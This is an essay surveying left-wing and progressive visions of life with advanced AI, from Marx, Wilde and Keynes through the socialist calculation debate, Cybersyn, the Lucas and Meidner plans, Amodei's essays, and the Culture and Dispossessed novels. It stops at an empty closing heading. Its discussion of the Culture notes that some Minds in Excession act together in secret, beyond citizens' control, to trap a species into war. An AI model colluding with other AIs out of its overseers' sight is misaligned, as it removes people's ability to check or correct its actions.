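# Left-wing and progressive visions of a good future with advanced AI, and how fully they have been written out

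## What a full vision would have to say

Socialists, progressives and trade unionists have written since the nineteenth century about machines that could free people from work, and since the 2010s about artificial intelligence (AI) in particular. They write about a future with advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people are now paid to do, including work that needs judgement. Some describe how people would live in such a future, while others propose a tax, a fund or a law to settle who gets the money. Critics complain that the left has no positive vision of AI, and judging that complaint requires first deciding what a vision ought to contain.

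### Socialists, progressives and the labour movement

Socialists want to change who controls the economy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism*, capitalism leaves most of the means of production (the land, tools, buildings and machines people work with) in private hands, and socialism at a minimum puts them under "social, democratic control". Socialists disagree about much else. Some would keep extensive markets, and most but not all distrust the profit motive. A 1924 dictionary of socialism listed forty definitions of the word.

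Progressives mostly want to keep private firms and correct what markets do through regulation, taxes and public services. The labour movement consists of trade unions and the parties and campaigns built around them. A union answers to members who have jobs now, so its aims are more immediate, such as better pay, hours and safety, and a say when the employer brings in a new machine. Many people belong to more than one of these camps, but the camps respond to AI differently. If a company plans to replace its call-centre staff with software, the union may ask for notice and retraining, the progressive for a tax on the company, and the socialist for the company to be brought into social ownership.

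### One firm, two stories

Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which goes to workers as pay, and the capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. The terms also apply to a single firm. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year after paying its suppliers, and pays 60 in wages and 40 to the people who own it, lend it money or rent it its buildings. Its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. If it automates and still earns 100 but pays only 20 in wages, its labour share falls to 20% and its capital share rises to 80%.

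Suppose the original 60 paid thirty people 2 each, and the new machines let the firm produce as much as before with the labour of ten. In the story of loss, the firm dismisses the other twenty, who lose 40 between them, and the owners gain 40. In the story of liberation, all thirty stay, split the remaining work and still receive 2 each, so a 39-hour week becomes a 13-hour week on full pay. The machines and the output are the same in both stories, which differ only in who receives the 40 that the firm no longer needs to spend on wages.

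The capital share measures how much income comes from ownership, not who is rich. If the thirty workers owned the firm, paid themselves the old hourly wage and took the rest as dividends, the labour share would still be 20%, yet all 100 would go to workers. Much left-wing writing about AI depends on this distinction. One response to a rising capital share is to push it back down by defending jobs and wages. Another is to let it rise and spread the ownership.

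The example leaves out that machines cost money, that competitors cut their prices and so pass some of the gain to customers, and that dismissed workers often find other jobs. For much of the twentieth century, labour's share of national income was so steady that economists spoke of a law, although later research found that it has fallen since the 1980s in most large economies. Economists also have a formula that shows when automation raises capital's share. Advanced AI weakens the most comforting of these points, that dismissed workers often find other jobs, because by definition it could do most of those jobs too.

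### Utopian and distributional accounts

A distributional account describes who receives the income and wealth that AI creates, and by what mechanism. A utopian account describes how people would live in the good future. "Utopian" is neutral here, though it usually implies praise or blame. Thomas More coined "utopia" in 1516. In *Real Utopias as Destination, Process and Strategy*, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright explains that the "u" merges the Greek for "good" with the Greek for "no", so the word means a good place that exists nowhere. Wright, who spent years working on what he called real utopias, admitted that the phrase contradicts itself and warned that the search for perfection can get in the way of making things better.

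It is easy to give either kind of account without the other. A novelist can set a book in a town where nobody works for money and never explain who keeps the power station running. A finance ministry can design a detailed tax on AI profits without considering how people without jobs would spend their time. A distributional account would explain how the twenty dismissed workers get their 2 back, and a utopian account would describe what they do with their 39 free hours.

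### The six questions

This report uses six questions of its own to measure how fully a vision covers both sides. The writers discussed here did not set out to answer them. The answers in the table are invented to show the difference between a vague answer and a worked-out one.

| Question | A vague answer | A worked-out answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI do in it? | Machines take over the drudgery. | Software does the office work and robots the farm and warehouse work. Nursing, teaching and repairs still need people, for about 15 hours a week each. |
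| Who owns it? | AI belongs to all of us. | A national trust owns the largest models and the data centres. It cannot sell them, and it rents them to private firms. |
| How do the gains reach people, and in what amounts? | Everyone shares in the abundance. | The state taxes owners' income at 50% and pays out the proceeds every month, the same sum to each adult. |
| How do people spend their time? | People follow their passions. | They work two days a week, take a year's paid leave in every seven, and share the care of old people by a local rota. |
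| Who decides how AI is built and used? | AI comes under democratic control. | Staff elect half the board of any firm that trains large models, and can delay a new system for six months. |
| How does society get there? | It happens once enough people demand it. | A government passes the trust law in its first year, pays the old shareholders in 30-year bonds, and limits how much money they can move abroad. |

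A detailed answer can still be a bad one, but readers can check it and argue with it more usefully than they can with "everyone shares in the abundance". In the example firm, a 50% tax on the owners' 80 raises 40, which is what the workers lost, and leaves the owners with the 40 they had before automation. A critic could reply that owners facing such a tax might never have bought the machines.

The six questions leave out ideals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on socialism divides any socialist view into its ideals, the institutions that would realise them, and the process of getting from the present society to the new one. The first five questions concern institutions and life under them, and the sixth concerns the process. Left-wing accounts seldom lack ideals. Karl Marx elaborated so little on the most famous one, "from each according to his abilities, to each according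 to his needs", that the entry includes interpretations of it both as a prediction of how people will feel and as a statement of what they owe one another. It is a vague answer to the question about gains, because someone has to assess the needs.

Ownership and decision-making are separate questions because settling one does not settle the other. *Ownership & Control* (2019), an article in the American left-wing magazine Current Affairs, quotes a passage in which George Orwell wrote that socialism required more than common ownership. It also required roughly equal incomes, political democracy and an end to hereditary privilege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "statism" for a system in which the state runs the economy but the people do not run the state, and treats it as distinct from socialism. Conversely, a government can leave an AI company in private hands and still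 use licences to control what it may build.

A writer can also answer one question in detail and say almost nothing about the others. Liat Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that every citizen have an AI agent trained on that citizen's political views, and that these agents vote on every bill. Owners could decide how much freedom to give their agents and step in on particular votes, and changes to basic principles would need a separate procedure, as constitutions require now. This is a fairly complete answer to the question of who decides. Lavi concedes that the transition would need leaders who win power, build the system and then step aside, and calls the difficulty close to paradoxical. Lavi's only reply is a version of Pascal's wager, that a model nobody develops will certainly never come into use, while a developed one has some slight chance. Lavi does not say who would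 receive the income from AI.

### A comparison from the AI industry

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei usually writes about the dangers of AI, but here he wanted to describe what would be worth having if they were overcome. The essay is a useful comparison because it is long, about 14,000 words, and in places very specific.

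Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is most specific about what AI can do. Powerful AI, as he defines it, is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. It can direct robots and laboratory equipment, and it runs as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed, that can work separately or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and argues that it would still be limited by how fast cells grow, the need to run experiments in sequence, and a lack of some data. He therefore estimates that powerful AI could speed up biology's major discoveries at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, but he doubts that anything could fit 100 years into one.

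Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is economic growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per head, 20% growth gives about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is near China's, and population growth would lower both.

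"Work and meaning" comes last and takes up about 1,000 words. Amodei attributes its brevity to "a lack of clear answers". He is fairly relaxed about meaning. He argues that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not mind, that he enjoys swimming and playing video games even though they produce nothing of economic value, and that meaning comes mostly from other people. The economic problem worries him more. He expects people to keep their jobs for a while by doing the part of each task that AI does badly. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that this stops working, and then "our current economic setup will no longer make sense".

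Amodei offers a few possibilities for what would replace it. One is a large basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. He gives it one sentence and no amount, and he suspects it would be only a small part of a solution. Another is an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people according to what the systems judge worth rewarding. He also mentions Whuffie, the reputation points that serve as money in a science-fiction novel by Cory Doctorow. The essay never deals with inequality of wealth directly. In the section on poverty he calls it a harder problem than access to medicine and defers it to the section on work, where he sets it aside as a separate matter that he has already discussed.

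He addresses ownership only by implication, when he calls for close cooperation between "private AI companies and democratic governments". He has a plan for who decides and how to get there, but only for relations between states. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep them from its rivals, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. He has no similar plan for the economy. He doubts that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, the old question of whether planners could run an economy without market prices, and he thinks governments should not hand economic policy to an AI even if it could. Yet his example of a society with the right values, near the end, is the Culture, a society without money in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks.

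Lavi quotes the essay's passage on democracy and calls it "true and inspiring", but distrusts it as part of a campaign for the companies that own the technology. The suspicion is reasonable, given who wrote the essay, but it does not bear on the medical forecasts, whose accuracy depends on biology. It applies more to the thin passages on income and ownership, where the head of an AI company has the most to lose.

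Amodei went further in January 2026, in the economy chapter of *The Adolescence of Technology*. He repeats his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and foresees personal fortunes "well into the trillions" of dollars. He calls for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, but names no rate. He reports that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and suggests that companies might keep paying employees long after their work stops being worth the money. He sees all of these as ways to buy time, and hopes AI itself can eventually help redesign markets so that they work for everyone.

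## Socialist writing on machines, free time and planning, 1857 to 1993

Amodei expects the present economic setup to stop making sense once machines can do most work. Karl Marx came to a similar view of factory machinery in the winter of 1857–58, in notebooks he never published. The first complete English translation was Marx's *Grundrisse* (1973). Later writers on automation keep returning to about twenty pages of it, which they call the "Fragment on Machines".

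### Free time

Marx held that goods exchange in proportion to the labour time needed to make them. He divided the working day into necessary labour, in which the worker produces the equivalent of the wage, and surplus labour, in which the worker produces the employer's profit. If an eight-hour day splits evenly between the two, a machine that doubles what an hour's work produces cuts necessary labour from four hours to two. Leaving aside the cost of the machine, the worker could then go home after six hours on the same real wage, and the employer would still have four hours of surplus labour. According to Marx, employers instead keep the day at eight hours and take six of them as surplus labour, so he thought it absurd to claim that they share the gains by shortening the working day.

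Marx argued that as machines improve, the worker becomes a "watchman and regulator" who stands beside the production process. Output then depends more on the state of science than on hours worked. Society as a whole has built up that science, which Marx called the general intellect, and capital gets it "free of charge". But because firms profit from surplus labour, they keep reducing the labour time that production needs, while still measuring wealth by labour time. Once labour is no longer the main source of wealth, Marx wrote, labour time "ceases and must cease to be its measure". He expected production for exchange to collapse at that point, and society to cut necessary work to a minimum so that everyone has time for art and science. He quoted an anonymous English pamphlet of 1821, which called a nation truly wealthy when the working day is six hours rather than twelve.

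It is not clear why the collapse has to happen. A company that owns the only machine of its kind can keep charging for its output, however little labour goes into it, and Marx gives no reason why it would have to stop. Soon afterwards in the same notebook, he noted that under capital the time machines set free is free time "for a few". That arrangement could last indefinitely, with rich owners and people without wages. *Marx against Marx*, a close reading in the journal tripleC, finds the fragment too narrowly concerned with machinery and out of step with the rest of Marx's thought, which is a reason not to treat it as his settled view. Marx did write that machinery stays useful when it "ceases to be capital", so a society could keep the machines and change the owners. He did not describe the new owners or how they would take over.

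Oscar Wilde was clearer about ownership. In *The Soul of Man* (1900), first published in 1891 as "The Soul of Man under Socialism", one man owns a machine that does the work of five hundred. The five hundred men it replaces go hungry, and the owner has five hundred times as much as he should. If everyone owned the machine, everyone would gain. Like the example firm in the previous section, Wilde's machine can bring either loss or liberation. Wilde thought the aim of man was leisure, not labour. He wanted machines to mine the coal, stoke the steamers, clean the streets and "run messages on wet days", while people made or read beautiful things, or did nothing much.

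Wilde also warned that socialism would leave people worse off than before if it gave governments economic power to match their political power. His state is therefore a voluntary association that makes and distributes useful goods but does not govern, and nobody may force anyone to work. He simply assumed that machines could do all the unpleasant jobs.

The most exact forecast of free time came from a liberal economist, John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He relied on compound growth, and an eightfold rise in a century takes about 2.1% a year. By then, people would have met their absolute needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have. The wish to outdo the neighbours has no limit, but he expected most people to turn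 their energy to something other than getting richer. He proposed three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because he thought people would need some work to be contented and should share out what was left.

Keynes warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when the economy saves labour faster than it finds new uses for it, and he feared something like a collective nervous breakdown. He thought most of the rich, who already had leisure without duties, had "failed disastrously" at it. He also told readers to go on honouring avarice for at least another century, because he believed only avarice could get them out of scarcity.

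Average incomes in Britain and the United States have since risen into the range he predicted, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived. He was extending a real trend, as the full-time American week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* attributes the failure to distribution, because the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. Keynes himself had offered another possible explanation, that people's wish to stay ahead of others has no limit. He did not ask who would own the machines, and he assumed that nearly everyone would gain what the average person gained.

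By the 1960s computers were starting to run machines, and some Americans doubted that most people could keep getting their income from jobs. Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* reported that W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald drafted a statement about this. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent it to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March 1964. The signers included the socialist Michael Harrington, the student leader Tom Hayden, the Detroit car worker James Boggs and the chemist Linus Pauling. The statement described three revolutions, in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", the joining of computers to self-regulating machines.

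The committee argued that an economy that distributes buying power through jobs needs nearly everyone to be employed. When machines replace workers, fewer people can buy what factories make, so factories stand idle while people go without. The committee wanted the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", in place of the existing patchwork of welfare, but it never specified an amount.

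*The Triple Revolution* was more specific about the transition. It proposed adding 100,000 teachers, building 700,000 to a million low-cost homes and spending at least $2 billion on public works each year. The committee estimated that $2 billion would create 300,000 to 400,000 jobs, enough for at most a twentieth of the 8 million people it thought wanted work. It also proposed a tax on excess profits, government licences to control the speed of automation, and planning bodies at every level to draw up a national inventory of needs. Theobald and Boggs dissented in a footnote, arguing that measures like public works suited the old economy of scarcity better than the new one.

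The forecast failed quickly. The committee had called promises of jobs "a cruel and dangerous hoax" when official unemployment was about 5.5%. By 1966 the rate was below 4%, and it stayed there for the rest of the decade. The guaranteed income may still have been a good idea, but the episode shows the risk of predicting the end of jobs from a few years of figures. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964), a reply from the socialist left, accepted the committee's diagnosis but rejected the guaranteed income as a solution. It argued that capitalism could not resolve the conflict between tying incomes to employment and raising productivity by eliminating jobs.

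### Planning without a market

If the public owned the machines, somebody would still have to decide how much steel to make and what to do with it. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that no socialist planner could decide this rationally. A planner can build a bridge with more steel and less labour, or the reverse, but cannot tell which is cheaper without prices for both. If nobody buys and sells steel, it has no price.

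Friedrich Hayek, also an Austrian, made a more practical argument in the 1930s, as did the British economist Lionel Robbins. They accepted that planners could write down the equations of a whole economy, but thought there were far too many to solve. In the 1940s Hayek made a better objection, that the facts a planner needs are known only in pieces by many different people, such as the shipper who knows which steamers sail half empty. Much of this knowledge never reaches a statistical office. Prices get round this difficulty, because when tin becomes scarce its price rises and users economise on it without having to know why.

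In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Hayek and Robbins's argument about equations by proposing that socialist planners could copy the market by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967) he thought even that unnecessary. He wrote that his reply to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", since an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He considered the market itself a poor kind of computer because it worked slowly, overshot, and made some people richer and others poorer with every price change on the way to the answer.

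Lange was more cautious than this much-quoted passage suggests. He conceded that some economic problems were too big for any computer, and that only actual sales could confirm a forecast of what consumers would buy. He thought computers were especially useful for planning long-term investment, where current prices are a poor guide because investment changes incomes, techniques and even wants. He pointed out, for example, that people did not want television sets until there was a television industry.

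The computer would solve larger versions of this problem. An economy makes only steel and electricity. Making a unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.3 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity uses up 0.1 units of each. The public wants 100 units of each to consume. How much of each must the economy produce in total?

If the public wants 100 units each of steel and electricity, a planner can start with those amounts as targets. Making 100 units of steel uses 20 of steel and 30 of electricity, and making 100 units of electricity uses 10 of each, so industry needs 30 units of steel and 40 of electricity. Adding these to what the public wants raises the targets to 130 and 140. Meeting the new targets takes 40 units of steel and 53 of electricity, so the targets rise again. Each correction is about a third the size of the one before.

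| Round | Steel | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| First guess | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 130 | 140 |
| 2 | 140 | 153 |
| 3 | 143.3 | 157.3 |
| 4 | 144.4 | 158.7 |
| 5 | 144.8 | 159.2 |
| Where it settles | 144.9 | 159.4 |

The economy must make about 145 units of steel and 159 of electricity, a result calculated without prices. Steelmaking uses 29 units of the steel and power generation uses 16, which leaves 100.

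The method also works for very large economies. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell calculated that solving a million equations the textbook way would have taken a 1980s supercomputer 50 billion seconds, or about 1,600 years (they wrote 16,000, apparently a slip). The economist Alec Nove had quoted an estimate that a full plan for Ukraine alone would take the whole world's population ten million years. But most products use only a few others as inputs, so a program can ignore the rest and repeat the simple rounds above. For 10 million products with 200 inputs each and 100 rounds, Cockshott and Cottrell estimated a little over half an hour on a machine that carries out a billion instructions a second. Lange was therefore right, against Hayek, that the equations could be solved.

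The calculation can't choose between methods, though, which is the problem Mises's bridge illustrated. Suppose an engineer offers another way to make steel, which uses 0.1 steel and 0.5 electricity per unit. The same procedure now gives about 132 steel and 184 electricity, so the new method saves 13 units of steel but uses 25 more of electricity. If both products take an hour's labour per unit, on top of the inputs, the old method takes less labour, at 304 hours against 316. If a unit of electricity takes only a quarter of an hour, the new one takes less, at 178 hours against 185. The planner needs some common unit for comparing methods. Labour time will do, but it ignores other scarce things such as land, oil and clean air.

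Hayek's remaining objection is that the input numbers may be wrong. A plant manager who reports the 0.2 and the 0.3 has a reason to exaggerate them if his quota depends on them, and an engineer who could cut the 0.3 to 0.25 may not know it until she has tried. The public's demand for 100 units is even harder to find out, because people discover what they want partly by seeing what is on sale and at what price. A faster computer gets to the answer sooner, but it doesn't make these numbers more accurate.

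Chile tried to improve the reports after the socialist Salvador Allende became president in 1970. His government nationalised a large part of industry, and in 1971 it hired the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run it. Beer's Project Cybersyn linked state factories to Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Factories sent in figures such as output, stocks and absence. A program on a single mainframe looked for unusual changes in the figures and warned the factory's managers. The warning went to the next level up only if they failed to fix the problem in time. Beer's team also built a prototype operations room with screens on the walls and control buttons in the arms of the chairs.

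When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used Cybersyn's telex network to find out what was running short and to direct the trucks still on the road. This was the project's best-known success, though it owed more to the telex machines than to the computer. General Augusto Pinochet's coup ended the project in September 1973. *Allende's Central Planning Machine*, published in the Mises Institute's Mises Wire, presents Chile as the sequel to Lange's claim. The comparison is misleading, since Cybersyn did not calculate a plan for the economy. Beer wanted to leave most decisions in the factory and pass on only the exceptions, and in this he accepted a good deal of Hayek's argument. The project ran for too short a time, and in too much turmoil, to show whether it could have worked.

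Cockshott and Cottrell wrote after the Soviet collapse and thought socialists were partly to blame for the poor reputation of planning. In their introduction, they complain that Marx, Engels and Lenin were much better at criticising capitalism than at describing what would replace it. They call the Soviet Union socialist, blame much of its failure on the lack of democracy, and promise to describe economic mechanisms and political institutions in far more detail than earlier writers had. They largely keep that promise, and they answer the question about gains with a specific amount.

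Workers in their system earn one labour credit per hour, whatever the job. The credits are not money. Nobody can pass them on, shops cancel them when they hand over the goods, and they might expire at the end of the year. Goods cost roughly as many credits as the hours it takes to make them, including the hours that went into their materials and machines. Owners of property receive nothing for owning it. Cockshott and Cottrell divided Britain's net product for 1987 by the hours worked and put the value of an hour at about £7.50, or £300 for a 40-hour week. The median woman worker earned £145 a week at the time. The £300 is before tax, which would have to pay for health care, schools and new investment, so the gain in spending money would have been smaller than it looks. Everyone would pay the same number of credits in tax, and a referendum would decide what share of national income to invest.

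They also have a partial answer to Hayek's question about wants. Planners would price consumer goods at whatever level clears the shelves. If a product that takes 10 hours to make sells for 12 credits, people value it at more than the labour it takes, and the planners order more. If it sells for 8, they order less. They proposed that each workplace keep its labour costs on a personal computer and phone any changes in to a centre, which would broadcast updated figures for a million products on television text pages every 20 minutes. This ingenious use of 1990 equipment would deal with delay, but it does less about managers who misreport or inventions that nobody has yet thought to try. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski add that the biggest companies already plan internally on a huge scale, though those companies can still look up outside prices.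 Aaron Benanav's 2025 proposal tries to solve the remaining problem more through institutions than computing.

Labour credits become a problem once machines do most of the work, because they measure wealth by labour time, and Marx expected labour time to stop being the measure of wealth at that point. If automation cut the necessary week from forty hours to ten, ten credits would buy what forty had bought, and the system would still work as long as everyone could have a share of the ten hours. But if the remaining work required skills that few people had, those few would earn all the credits. A basic income would solve this, but Cockshott and Cottrell rejected the British Green Party's version. They thought it accepted unemployment as inevitable, needed high income taxes, and would make the working majority resent those who chose "subsidised idleness". These objections are reasonable in an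 economy with work for everybody, which is what they were planning for.

### Ownership from below

In 1976, two groups of trade unionists made proposals for the firm rather than for national planning. One group worked at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft parts with many military customers, which was cutting jobs. A joint committee of shop stewards from its plants asked what else the company's workers and machines could make. They wrote to outside experts, got very few answers, and then sent a questionnaire to their own members. The resulting Lucas Plan of January 1976 listed about 150 products, including kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines, hybrid engines, and a vehicle that could run on both road and rails.

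For dangerous jobs such as mining or firefighting, the stewards proposed automated devices that a skilled worker could operate from a distance, so that the machine would extend the worker's skill and not replace it. Mike Cooley, a designer at the company and one of the plan's leading figures, had watched computer-aided design make his colleagues' work routine, and thought engineers could have built the software differently. Few other left-wing documents of the period describe what workers would want technology to do if they had a choice.

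The stewards' weakness was that they left ownership of the company unchanged and tried to win the plan through collective bargaining. Management refused to negotiate over it, insisting that choosing products was its own business, and the Labour government didn't force the issue, though some ministers were sympathetic. The company dismissed Cooley in 1981. Heat pumps and hybrid engines did later become large industries under other owners.

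The Swedish trade union confederation, LO, sought collective ownership of company shares. Its unions bargained for equal pay for equal work across the whole economy, so workers in the most profitable firms accepted lower wages than their employers could afford, and shareholders kept the difference. The LO economist Rudolf Meidner, with Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond, designed a plan to recover the difference for workers without taking cash out of the firms. Every year, each large company would issue new shares worth 20% of its profits and give them to funds that the unions ran on behalf of all wage earners. No worker could personally own or sell these shares. LO's congress adopted the plan in 1976.

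Suppose a company has equity (the shareholders' stake) of 1,000 and makes a 10% profit of 100. It issues new shares worth 20 to the fund, which then holds 20 out of 1,020, just under 2%. The old owners' fraction shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the funds have about 18% after ten years and 33% after twenty. After 35 years the old owners' fraction is 1/1.02³⁵, almost exactly a half. The funds reach half in about 18 years if the company earns 20% on its equity, and in about 70 if it earns 5%.

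So the more a company earned, the sooner its workers would control it. Machines that raised the capital share would also speed up the transfer, which makes the plan one of the few early proposals that would work better as automation advanced. It also includes a method and a timetable for moving from private to common ownership, which Marx and Wilde left open. It is much weaker on who decides. The funds would have put a large part of Swedish industry under union officials, and a worker who disliked how they voted the shares had no obvious way to stop them. Employers called the plan confiscation, and in effect it was, since nobody would pay the old shareholders for the half they lost.

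The plan hurt the Social Democrats, LO's allies, who lost office in September 1976 after more than forty years, in an election where nuclear power also counted against them. They returned to office in 1982 and passed a much weaker version in December 1983. Under the new law, five regional funds bought shares on the stock market with money from a tax on profits and a small payroll levy. The law limited how much of any company the funds could hold and set the payments to end in 1990. Tens of thousands of people had marched against it in Stockholm that October. During the parliamentary debate, a photographer caught the Social Democratic finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds he was there to defend. None of the funds came close to controlling a large company. A centre-right government took office in 1991, abolished them, and put much of the money into research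 foundations, some of which still pay for Swedish science.

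## Left-wing fiction about life with intelligent machines, 1974 to 2017

Rudolf Meidner worked out how Swedish workers could come to own their companies, but not what an ordinary week would be like once they did. Novelists have more room to describe daily life. The longest left-wing account of life among thinking machines is Iain M. Banks's Culture series, which Amodei admires and which ran from *Consider Phlebas* in 1987 to *The Hydrogen Sonata* in 2012. Ursula K. Le Guin and Cory Doctorow each wrote one novel on related themes, about people who have much less than Banks's characters do.

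### Life in the Culture

The Culture is a society of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Most live on Orbitals, which are ring-shaped artificial worlds. Superintelligent AIs, which Banks calls Minds, run the Orbitals and the starships. The novels mostly follow spies, mercenaries and misfits. The clearest account of how the society works is Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, which the novelist Ken MacLeod posted on Usenet for him in August 1994.

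The Culture has no money, and nobody has to work. Factories run themselves, and the machines that do the dull work are not conscious, so in Banks's view nobody exploits them. Some jobs need intelligent supervision, which people or conscious machines provide because they enjoy it. The Culture can adjust the amount of supervision to match how many want to do it, which Banks thought important because people "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless".

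Banks has far more to say than Marx or Amodei about what people do instead. People in the Culture live for three and a half to four centuries, usually in loose family groups that share a house or a cluster of houses, and they never stop studying. Up to a tenth of them may be travelling at any time. They can change sex over about a year, and release drugs from their own glands at will, with no side effects. Banks admitted that this was partly wish-fulfilment, but he also gave it a political use. If one sex had worse lives, people would change to the other, and the imbalance would reveal the injustice. If most people spent their days drugged, the Culture would know that something was wrong with everyday life.

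Anyone may propose a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. On local matters the people affected decide. The Mind that runs the Orbital usually carries out the result, and humans take turns as go-betweens. Ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight the great war of the series, and the minority declared itself neutral. There are no laws. Rude people stop getting invitations to parties, and a murderer gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Anyone who dislikes all this can leave, but loses access to the Culture's technology.

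Banks meant this as politics. He wrote that a planned economy could be both more productive and morally better than a market, and he knew how unfashionable that was in 1994. He objected that markets make no distinction between materials lying idle and conscious beings in misery. Like Cockshott and Cottrell a year earlier, he thought real planned economies had lacked the participation of ordinary citizens. He did not take up Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, and in the novels he hardly needs to, because a Mind would know such things as which steamers were half empty.

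In a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), Banks described the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and said he pretty much despised American libertarianism. He had begun imagining the Culture in the 1970s, when he found British science fiction miserable and American science fiction too right-wing. He also had a mercenary for a hero and wanted him to fight on the good side.

### Citizens or pets

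Banks wrote that a starship does not need humans to run it, and that those on board have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, leave out the words about starships and quote this as a description of humans in the Culture generally. The slip may not matter much, since Minds usually run Orbitals too.

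Banks let his characters raise the objection from the start. In *Consider Phlebas*, Horza, who fights for the Culture's religious enemies, tells a Culture agent that machines rule her people. In *Look to Windward* (2000), an exiled composer mocks citizens who have removed every danger from their lives and invent dangers to amuse themselves.

In the essay, Banks replied that nothing in the Culture is compulsory and anyone can leave. He conceded that its humans would find mere enjoyment a bit empty, and that they need the good works of Contact, the branch that deals with other civilisations, to feel useful at second hand. He also told Roberts that technology in the Culture is entirely at people's command, meaning that nobody there starves for refusing to work, so nobody has to put up with a machine they dislike. That would be a great improvement on a warehouse where software sets the pace,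 but the critics are asking about a different kind of control. Citizens can refuse, vote and leave, but none of this stops Minds from acting together in secret, as some do in *Excession* (1996) to trap a cruel species into a war.

Life in the Culture therefore depends on the Minds being kind. Banks thought their designers could help by giving AIs a wish to live, to experience things and to enjoy their own thinking. The few that turn out badly can choose redesign, a smaller role or exile. The conservative historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, considers it very unlikely that the priorities of such AIs would match those of humans. The Marxist economists Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, think the novels are good because Banks leaves the problem open. He shows people who are free from want but dependent on superior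 beings, and makes the reader uneasy about it. This is a good defence of the novels, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the Culture as a plan.

### Plenty and scarcity

Ferguson also doubts that AI will bring limitless abundance, which the Culture depends on. Banks estimated that the matter in one Earth-sized planet would make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for perhaps 50 billion people. Together they would hold 75 trillion people, two and a half times the Culture's population. With that much room, nobody has to ask who gets the land or how large each share should be, so the question of how the gains reach people doesn't arise.

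Banks knew that some things would stay scarce. In *Look to Windward*, there are too few seats for a concert, so people trade favours for tickets, and a character remarks that they have reinvented money. Banks also told Roberts that a utopia can be idealistic, with no scarcity and the freedom to do as it pleases, or practical, doing its best for everybody with whatever it has. He said even hunter-gatherers could manage the practical sort. The Culture is the idealistic sort.

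In Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974), some 20 million anarchists live on Anarres, a dry and poor moon, without money, private property or police. Their computers keep lists of jobs and of people who want them, but don't think. The office that runs the computers is called Divlab, for "division of labour". *Le Guin, Ursula. The Dispossessed* (JLW, 2016), a blog post, collects the passages that explain how this works. People looking for work ask at Divlab what is open in their line, which a clerk can find out in under five minutes, and they may turn a job down. One day in ten, a local committee can ask anyone to help with the dirty work. A posting to somewhere dangerous, such as a mercury mine, normally lasts half a year. As a result, the crews there consist largely of learners, and the characters accept the inefficiency in order to share the danger. Members of the body that coordinates production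 are chosen by lot, train for a year and serve for four.

Then a drought comes. Divlab sends people wherever the work is, couples spend long periods apart, and hardly anyone refuses, because refusing looks selfish to the neighbours. One character, Tirin, writes an unpopular play, qualifies as a mathematics teacher and asks for a post. Divlab puts him on a road crew. He protests that this must be a mistake, but the computers assign him there again. His friends disagree about whether somebody was punishing him. This episode is more useful to anyone designing a computerised plan than anything in the Culture novels, because it shows how a person with a grudge could hide behind a machine that everyone believes to be neutral.

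The World Socialist Movement's review *The Dispossessed* points out the same weakness, calling Anarres "remarkably centralized" for an anarchist society, since the computers and main offices are all in one city. Le Guin's settlers knew centralization was a lasting danger and relied on vigilance to contain it. Anarchist FAQ's *The Dispossessed at 50* (2024) still calls the novel "by far the best account of an anarchist society, warts and all". Le Guin is vaguer about how workplaces make decisions and how anyone works out how much cloth or grain the moon needs.

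### Getting there

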